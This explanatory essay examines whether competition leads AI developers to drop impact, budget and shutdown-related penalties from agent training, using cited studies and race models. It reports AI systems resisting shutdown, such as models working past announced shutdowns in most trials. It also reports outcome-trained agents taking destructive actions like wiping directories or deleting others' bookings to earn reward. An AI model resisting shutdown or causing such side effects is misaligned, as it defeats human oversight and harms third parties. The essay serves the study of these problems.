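# Racing models and the choice to drop safety penalties in agent training

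## The three training penalties and the choice to keep them

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages, running commands and spending money. Developers improve agents through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and a score, called the reward, determines which of its habits grow stronger. Developers can also subtract from the reward when the agent does something unwanted while completing the task. An impact penalty lowers the reward for changes to the agent's surroundings that the task did not need. A budget penalty lowers it for the tokens (units of text), tool calls or money the agent uses. An interruption penalty removes what the agent could gain by resisting or avoiding interruption. Together, these are called the restraint penalties.

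If safety penalties make agents less capable, a developer that keeps them risks losing to one that does not. Some think competition will therefore lead developers to drop the penalties. Others think rivals can restrain each other, and still others think only a rule that binds every developer at once will work. The outcome depends largely on how much the penalties reduce capability, what rivals can see of each other's training, and what customers pay for.

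### What a reward for outcomes leaves out

Suppose an office agent with access to email, a calendar and a file system has to book a room for tomorrow's ten-person meeting and invite everyone. In a method now common for training agents, the model attempts the same task several times, say eight, and a script scores the end state of each run 1 if the calendar holds the booking and the invitations have gone out, and 0 otherwise. If two runs succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely, in proportion to these differences.

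Now suppose one successful run found a free room and the other deleted a colleague's booking. Both score 1, so the training step strengthens both equally. If deleting bookings makes success more frequent, the agent will learn to do it more often. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this on system-administration and customer-service tasks with side rules such as "do not repeat a request that was just refused". Agents trained on outcomes alone learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell commands, a small model trained the same way averaged 3.71 destructive violations per episode, such as wiping a directory.

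Resource use and interruption have the same problem. A run of forty tool calls earns the same reward of 1 as a run of four. A run that postpones its scheduled shutdown and finishes earns 1, while one that accepts the shutdown halfway through earns 0. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites Amodei and colleagues (2016) for the general point that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may amount to indifference to all the others, so an agent might cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

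### The office agent under each penalty

The usual repair has the form

reward = task reward − w × (measured quantity)

where w is the weight the developer puts on restraint. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives an early version of this for impact, and adds that the task reward should have a ceiling. Without one, a large enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of damage.

**Impact.** The hard part is measuring "impact" without listing every possible side effect. Turner and colleagues do it through a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each action they ask how far it changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing:

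measured impact = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the reward the agent could still collect if it pursued auxiliary goal i from that point on. Say the office agent has three auxiliary goals, with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 if it does nothing, which sum to 2. Deleting the colleague's booking, which the agent cannot restore, changes them to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The changes sum to 1, so the measured impact is 0.5. With w at 0.67, the default in the paper, a successful run now earns about 0.67 instead of 1, and finding a free room becomes the better habit. (The office numbers are invented; the paper's own tests used small grid worlds, where randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent several kinds of side effect.)

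In those grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so success earned 1 − w, where w is the penalty's weight. When w was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

**Budget.** In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated email, calendar, file and banking tools, which is close to the office agent's job. Their budget B is 1.5 times the number of calls in a reference solution, and they measure the excess as max(0, calls − B) ÷ B. If booking the room takes four calls, the budget is six, and an agent that makes nine has an excess of 0.5. Their settings amount to a w of 0.075, so the agent loses 0.0375, which discourages extra calls without forbidding them. A developer can also set budgets in other units. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*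 (2026) uses model turns, tool calls or tokens.

*CARE-PO* (2026) points out that subtracting a penalty for each step does not guarantee that a failed run scores below a successful one. If w is 1 in the office example and the agent books the room in fourteen calls, it earns 1 − 8/6, about −0.33, which is less than the 0 it would earn by doing nothing. *CARE-PO* avoids this by multiplying the value of the finished task by an efficiency factor. In the extreme case, where Li and Shi trained on a penalty with no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every repetition.

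**Interruption.** Suppose a manager has set the office agent to stop at five o'clock, and the agent can edit that setting. A developer who deducts points for editing it must also foresee every other way of avoiding a stop. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, instead try to remove the agent's motive to avoid being stopped. Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), reduces the agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length.

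A simplified version of the method scores each run against the best possible run of its own length, so that good work before a five o'clock stop earns a full 1, and multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each earlier run of that length. Over four attempts, an agent that always dodges the stop collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. An agent that dodges it half the time collects 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. As with a fixed penalty, the agent gains nothing from this discount by systematically stretching its run, so it has no reason to spend effort on the stop setting. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. According to the LessWrong post on that work, the method cut the share of answers in which four models gave something up to influence their own shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with conventional training.

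Researchers disagree about how much danger this penalty averts. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned a goal at random from all the goals that fit its training rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that real models do not generalise at random, since a model that has learned not to steal one thing will mostly not steal another. He also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept working past an announced shutdown 88 to 95% of the time. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. I find Thorstad's objection to the random-goal assumption strong, but it doesn't settle how agents behave after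 heavy training on outcomes, which rewards them for finishing a task but not for stopping.

### What counts as a capability cost

The capability cost, k, is the capability a developer gives up by keeping the restraint penalties in full. It can be zero or negative. For example, when Abdelaziz and colleagues removed the budget penalty from one model's training, the model scored lower on all three of their benchmarks.

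An apparent loss of capability may be real, so that the agent cannot book the room however much leeway it gets. Or the agent may have kept the ability and scored lower because the benchmark rewards what the penalty discourages. An office agent that stops after six calls will do badly on a test that rewards forty attempts, and a developer can check for this by raising the budget and running the test again. Thorstad criticises DReST using a similar case, in which an agent collects coins in a grid and can press a button to lengthen the game. A DReST agent plays each length as well as possible but does not favour the longer game, so it ends up with fewer coins than an ordinary agent. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax", which is a fair criticism if the extra time was legitimately available. If a person wanted the agent to stop, however, collecting fewer coins is an intended effect of the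 penalty.

The remaining possibility is that the penalties make training take longer but don't change the final result. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates this delay from lost performance and development expense in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. In a race, a delay means a less capable model at any given date. If the frontier advances by one unit a month and the penalties add two weeks, k is about half a unit. Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs to match the other one. If it has to make two attempts and keep the better, the tax is 100%.

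### Keeping or dropping as a game

In this example, where all the numbers are illustrative, two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If they make the same choice about the penalties, each has an even chance of winning the market. If only one drops them, the capability it gains raises its chance to 70%. When the winner has dropped the penalties, the added risk of disaster, h, is 20%. In a disaster, each developer loses 50, whoever caused it.

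A developer that drops the penalties alone then expects 70 − (0.7 × 0.2 × 50) = 63, and its rival expects 30 − 7 = 23. If both drop them, each expects 50 − (0.2 × 50) = 40. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Disaster costs each developer 50 | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 50, 50 | 23, 63 |
| **A drops** | 63, 23 | 40, 40 |

Each developer does better by dropping the penalties, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps them, dropping moves the developer from 50 to 63, and if the rival drops them, it moves the developer from 23 to 40. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to drop them. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both end up with 40 when they could have had 50 by both keeping the penalties, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

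Now change one number. Let a disaster cost each developer 200.

| Disaster costs each developer 200 | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 50, 50 | 2, 42 |
| **A drops** | 42, 2 | 10, 10 |

A does best by matching B's choice. Keeping the penalties gives A 50 rather than 42 if B keeps them, and dropping them gives A 10 rather than 2 if B drops them. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both developers keep the penalties and one in which both drop them. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should keep the penalties if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to keep them.

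The game changes from a dilemma to an assurance game when each developer's loss from a disaster reaches about 143. Above about 333, keeping the penalties is the better choice whatever the rival does. The capability lost by keeping them, k, matters just as much. If k is zero, dropping the penalties no longer improves the odds of winning, and keeping them is better whenever a disaster would cause any loss. People who disagree about whether competition destroys restraint may therefore agree on all the game theory and disagree about the values of two or three quantities.

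### Harm that falls on others

The tables differ only in the harm the developers themselves bear. Suppose a disaster causes society 1,000 units of harm in total. In the first table, the two developers bear 100 of those units and everyone else bears 900. When both developers drop the penalties, the expected harm is 200 units, but they count only 20 of those in their own calculations.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. They expect companies to invest too little in preventing such harm. If the office agent deletes a booking inside the customer's own office, the customer can complain or leave, but a supplier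 that the agent floods with automated messages has no contract to cancel.

This happens even without a race. If a single developer has the whole market, worth 100 with the penalties and 115 without them, and bears 50 of the 1,000, dropping the penalties earns it an extra 15 and costs it an expected 10. It therefore drops them, at an expected cost to society of 200. Competition increases the incentive to do so.

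Developers have less reason to drop the penalties when they bear more of the harm themselves. Askell and colleagues discuss liability law, regulation and market pressure, but doubt that these are strong enough for AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers describes a worst case, since the people who run them care about harm to strangers. In the example, a court that made each developer pay 200 instead of 50 would turn the first table into the second, as would a board that cared enough about such harm.

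### From safety in general to these penalties

No published race model appears to treat impact, budget or interruption penalties by name, and the models describe safety more coarsely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each country a safety level between 0 and 1, where 1 is a moratorium and racing means 0.85, and converts the gap into a better chance of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model also uses a single safety level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety as requiring extra computation and time. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), companies choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in each round. Unsafe always gives a higher payoff within the round but adds risk that accumulates and does harm later.

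The closest case is a scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test questions for language models. Two fictional firms, NovaMind and Chronos AI, each decide whether to rush a release by skipping a full alignment pass or delay it to complete one. Each firm does best if it rushes while its rival delays and worst if it delays while its rival rushes, so rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the first table. The scenario differs in scale from dropping a restraint penalty, because an alignment pass is a whole stage of work and the penalty is one term in a reward function.

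Applying these models to the penalties is therefore an inference. It replaces the general safety level with a restraint level, s, which runs from 0 for a developer that has dropped all the penalties to 1 for one that keeps them in full. This works only if lowering s makes the agent more capable and disaster more likely. It is doubtful that dropping the budget penalty does either, since the penalty saves the developer money and excess tool calls are rarely dangerous in themselves. Dropping the impact and interruption penalties more plausibly adds risk, and the open question for them is the size of k.

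## The view that competition strips the penalties away

On this view, a developer that would rather keep the restraint penalties drops them because it expects to lose to a rival that has dropped its own. This can happen even if no developer is malicious or wrong about the danger. But the penalties must reduce capability enough to change who wins, and researchers can use a formal model to calculate how large that reduction must be. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

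### A race in which nobody knows who is ahead

The players are n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. With probability s its AI works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

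The number μ measures the importance of capability. A team can overtake most of the field by cutting safety when μ is small, but differences in skill and luck outweigh anything it could gain that way when μ is large.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams:

e = (own success − rival's success) ÷ (own success − disaster)

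If a developer values its own success at 100, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −100, then e is 100/200, or 0.5. At e = 1, the developer considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an organisation may know its staff and budget well and still not know how hard the problem is or which route leads to a solution. Since all the teams are in the same position, the task is to find one safety level that is a Nash equilibrium when they all choose it.

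Suppose every team has chosen safety level s, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to the team, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

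s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ is at least en.

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. As in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, all five would do better if they all chose complete safety, since each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach this low level of safety through a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to reductions by the others. They also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's, and find that the race is safest when teams know neither.

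### The same race with restraint penalties

To apply the model to agent training, replace the safety level with the restraint level s, and let full restraint cost k units of capability:

score = capability − k·s

Capability now varies over a range M, the capability spread. Dividing every score by k leaves the ranking unchanged and gives back the original formula with μ = M/k. Full restraint therefore survives when M/k is at least en, or

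k/M ≤ 1/(en).

With five developers and e = 1, the penalties could lower an agent's capability by up to 20% of the capability spread before any developer gained by weakening them. If the developers' agents might differ by as much as 50 points on some benchmark, that would be 10 points.

That generous allowance comes from an assumption that does not fit these penalties. In the original model, a winner with no safety is certain to cause a disaster. An agent trained without an impact penalty may delete bookings or wipe directories, but few people expect it to cause a catastrophe every time.

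The next step extends Armstrong and colleagues' model and is not in their paper. Suppose a winner that has dropped all the penalties causes a disaster with probability h, and this risk falls linearly to zero as s rises to 1. The winner then succeeds with probability 1 − h(1 − s).

The derivation runs as before. A developer that lowers s by ε raises its score by kε and its chance of winning by kε/M. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × [1 − h(1 − s)]. The cost is an extra disaster risk of hε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The cut therefore pays when

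(k/M) × e × [1 − h(1 − s)] > h/n.

If everyone keeps the penalties in full, s is 1 and the square bracket equals 1. No developer gains from a cut as long as

k/M ≤ h/(en).

If everyone has dropped them, the bracket equals 1 − h, and no developer gains from restoring any restraint once

k/M ≥ h/(en(1 − h)).

Between these two values the equilibrium is partial restraint, with s = M/(enk) − (1 − h)/h. (Larger cuts don't change the thresholds. If a small cut from full restraint doesn't pay, a large one doesn't either.)

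With five developers, e = 1 and h = 0.1, developers keep the penalties in full up to a relative cost of 2% and drop them entirely above about 2.2%. At 2.1%, they keep roughly half of the restraint.

Suppose the developers' capabilities could differ by up to six months of progress. Two per cent of that is less than four days. If keeping the penalties delayed each new agent by two weeks, that delay would be nearly 8% of the six months, and on these assumptions every developer would drop the penalties.

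The original model has no such cliff because the winner's prize is more likely to be destroyed when the teams keep less safety. Winning therefore becomes less attractive as safety falls, and s never quite reaches zero. But with h at 0.1, the prize keeps 90% of its expected value even after every team has dropped the penalties, so little slows the race.

A milder danger can therefore produce more disasters. At a relative cost of 5% and e = 1, five developers all keep full restraint if dropping it means certain disaster, so no disaster occurs. If dropping it means a 10% risk of disaster, they all drop it and face that risk. Each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its expected payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.18. This is the view's best argument because it applies to a risk that a sensible manager might accept.

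### Enmity and the number of rivals

Halving either e or n doubles both thresholds. The table shows the extended model's results for several combinations.

| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | Added risk (h) | Full restraint survives up to a k/M of | All restraint gone from a k/M of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
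| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculate the effect of sharing the prize. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away a share τ, and developers regard the donations as d times as bad as a disaster, enmity shrinks by the factor (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Giving away half the profits with d at 0.4 would lower e from 1 to 0.625. In the five-developer case, full restraint would then hold up to a relative cost of 3.2% instead of 2%, a modest improvement for half of the winner's profits.

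Adding developers makes the extra risk count less against a cut, but doesn't increase the gain from it, since n does not appear in kε/M. A developer with nine equally strong rivals expects to win one time in ten, and the extra risk in its own agent matters to it only when it wins.

More recent economic work supports the claim that more competitors mean more danger, but through a different mechanism. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more, smaller firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on that risk changes direction at a critical number of firms. According to the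 Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because those firms can then invest in both safety and speed. If the restraint penalties mainly take up computation and training time, a few large developers could presumably spare these more easily than many small ones.

An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result for the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but disaster strikes everyone if the least restricted technology passes an unknown danger point. Every player ends up with the same restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others, and the player keenest to win determines how loose they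 can get. The gain from loosening them is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The danger is therefore greatest with two competitors, as long as the players value winning much less than they fear disaster.

The results differ partly because a small advantage matters less in Polborn's contest when the field is crowded. Polborn also assumes that any player can cause the disaster, so a reckless player bears the extra risk whether or not it would have won. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause one. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for agents already on the market, since several companies sell them at once and any of those agents could do damage.

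When that assumption is added to the extended model, with five developers and h = 0.1, the limit for full restraint rises from 4% to 12% if e = 0.5. The limit stays at 2% if e = 1, because a developer that regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster has no reason to protect against disaster in the cases where it loses.

This seriously qualifies the view, but if a rival has dropped all its penalties, a developer that keeps its own loses ground without lowering the risk, which depends on the least restrained agent. Everyone dropping the penalties is therefore an equilibrium whenever keeping them puts a developer at any disadvantage, however small. Polborn also shows that if a capability advantage is decisive enough, minimal restrictions are the only equilibrium, even among players who care little about winning.

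### Who suffers from the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hits all the firms equally. Bova and colleagues note this assumption and suggest that it might hold if, for example, a disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. Many failures of AI agents would hurt some firms more than others. If one company's agent deletes its customers' files, its rivals may gain those customers.

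In the extended model, developers are barely more careful if a disaster ruins only the one that caused it. A developer deciding whether to leave full restraint compares the cut with a world in which its rivals cause no disasters, so how it would fare in a rival's disaster doesn't affect the decision. The limit for full restraint therefore stays at 2%. The point at which all restraint disappears moves only from 2.2% to 2.5%, even if a rival's disaster is as good for a developer as its own success.

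Harm to people outside the race makes a bigger difference. In the first table of the previous section, a disaster costs a developer 50, but the winner keeps a market worth 100. Success is therefore worth only 50 more to a developer than causing a disaster, but 100 more than losing, so e is 100/50 = 2. Armstrong and colleagues leave values of e above 1 out of their analysis because they associate them with teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A company can reach such a value without hatred because most of the harm falls on others. With five developers and h = 0.1, full restraint would then hold only up to a relative cost of 1%.

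A disaster that everyone shares can also keep developers in a race they would prefer not to run. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) examines why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that the technology could fail catastrophically. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they should wait. He models their behavior as a race to move first, in which failure causes general ruin linked to the speed of development, as well as the loss of the money invested.

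So dropping the assumption of equal suffering does not rescue restraint, though liability of the kind discussed earlier would help by lowering e.

### Penalties that differ in cost

The formula capability − k·s also assumes that every unit of restraint reduces capability by the same amount, and the extension assumes that every unit prevents the same amount of risk. But a developer can drop one penalty and keep another, or reduce the weight w on each.

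If the penalties contribute to safety independently, developers can judge each one roughly separately. A developer keeps a penalty if the loss it causes, as a share of M, is no more than the risk it prevents divided by en. Take an invented example with five developers and e = 1, where the impact penalty causes a loss of 1% of M and prevents 6 percentage points of disaster risk, while the interruption penalty causes a loss of 3% and prevents 4 points. Together they cause a loss of 4% and prevent 10 points. That loss is over the 2.2% threshold, so developers would drop both if they had to treat them as a package. If they can choose separately, they keep the impact penalty, since 1% is below 6/5, or 1.2%, but drop the interruption penalty, since 3% is above 4/5, or 0.8%.

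Developers will keep a budget penalty that improves the agent or saves money, however strong the competition. If a light impact penalty prevents most side effects with little loss of performance, they will keep it light instead of removing it. Competition then removes the restraint that reduces performance a lot for the risk it prevents, which is a weaker claim than that it removes all restraint.

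The opposite can also happen. Perhaps an agent is safe only with all the penalties in place, because an agent that avoids side effects during its task but evades shutdown can still do great harm. A developer that has dropped the interruption penalty would then get little protection from the impact penalty and have less reason to keep it, so dropping one penalty could lead it to drop the others. Nobody seems to have measured how the penalties interact, so the straight line is best treated as a middle case.

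### Races that last more than one round

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and then the race ends. Real developers train a new agent every few months and can restore a penalty they dropped. They can also wait to deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition leads firms to deploy too early when moving first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer might let a rival discover what an agent without an interruption penalty does when customers use it.

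Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race with several rounds. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe one by 1.5 steps. The payoffs within each round were:

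| Payoff to the participant | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever had made more progress won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie the two shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

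These rules put players under extreme pressure to choose Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length under the rules, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ends with 9 points plus half the prize, or 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected total is about 99. The players are equally capable, so μ in Armstrong and colleagues' model is zero and any cut in safety is enough to win. The only equilibrium in that model is then to take no precautions.

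Participants were more careful than that, choosing Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round on. The researchers had predicted in advance that a maximum risk of 90% would produce more Safe choices than one of 60%, but it did not. Participants' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, also did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

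The table compares these results with predictions from an evolutionary model of the same game. In the model, higher-earning strategies spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports these predictions for the model's main setting.

| Maximum setback risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

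At the two lower levels of risk, participants showed much more restraint than expected from the incentives alone, and at the highest they showed much less. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by giving success very little influence on which strategies spread and by adding more random switching, which is close to assuming that people hardly respond to the payoffs. This is a problem for predicting developers' behaviour directly from an equilibrium, whether that equilibrium favours restraint or not.

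A rival's last choice seemed to matter more. In one of the paper's simpler regressions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high in the round after a rival chose Unsafe as in the round after a rival chose Safe. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In a regression closer to their original plan, the link is weaker and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

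The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is significant only if the regression also accounts for each participant's first choice, and then only barely (p = 0.048). The rules could also explain this pattern without any fear of falling behind. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a participant who is sure to lose earns more by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing.

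The experiment's main weakness as evidence that competition strips safety away is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that played alone, it can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payoff in each round. It also left out harm to others, since a setback hurt only the winner. Participants played for a bonus of at most £5 and had no customers, employees or courts to answer to. The experiment does show that many people will take a steep personal risk to win a race of this kind, and it suggests that they copy each other's risks, but it doesn't estimate how often a company would drop a penalty.

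*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices looked different from most people's.

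The same researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear on the dispute over the number of rivals. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so the comparison can't settle which of the economic models is right.

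Language models also may not understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In the larger models tested for this, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, with the payoffs unchanged. A developer that asked such a model whether to keep its safety penalties could get either answer, depending on how it described itself.

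## The view that rivals can hold each other to restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, every team chooses its safety level once, so a developer that drops a penalty never faces its rivals' response. Real rivals can respond, and a disaster could end every developer's profits. If developers can also see what the others are doing, each may keep its safety penalties for as long as its rivals do, even with no regulator and no concern for anyone else.

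In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe pace for this reason.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed, and sets a threshold, the highest capability that is safe at that moment. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may rise as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leading firm pauses above the threshold, the risk remains until safety research catches up. Racing means developing at speed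 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance together both earn more. If α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and one unit of time is ten years, profits grow by about 10% a year when both firms race and about 5% a year when both pace.

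The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as the real race. If the hazard is constant anyway, two racing firms each expect

R = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

for every unit of current profit, where r is the rate at which they discount future profits. Two pacing firms face no hazard but grow more slowly, so each expects

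P = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. Here the threshold is 0.5.

Another cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If the firm is ahead and at the threshold, pacing lowers its growth by (1 − g)α but spares it the hazard. It gains from pacing alone only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. The table shows both comparisons with r = 3. The last column shows what the leader would earn if it paced, its rival raced and its lead never ran out.

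| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 |

The paper's main theorem divides the possibilities at these two cutoffs:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races sets the frontier itself, so it can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and no threat can make it accept less.
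- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not, because a firm with a lead would gain by pacing for a while.

On the ten-year scale, the cutoffs are roughly a 5% and a 10% chance of disaster per year. They rise when profits grow faster. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69 a year, and they would not agree to halve their speed until the chance of disaster reached about 29% a year. A market growing that fast could reward firms for taking risks that few outsiders would accept.

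Fiercer rivalry, however, can make restraint easier. If β is 1.8 instead of 1, pacing becomes possible at hazards of 0.1 and above, because the firms' advances largely cancel out and neither gains much by racing. Enmity had the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where firms could not respond to each other.

### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pace than race, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. If they are tied and one slows down, the rival crosses the threshold instead, so the slower firm loses profit and is no safer.

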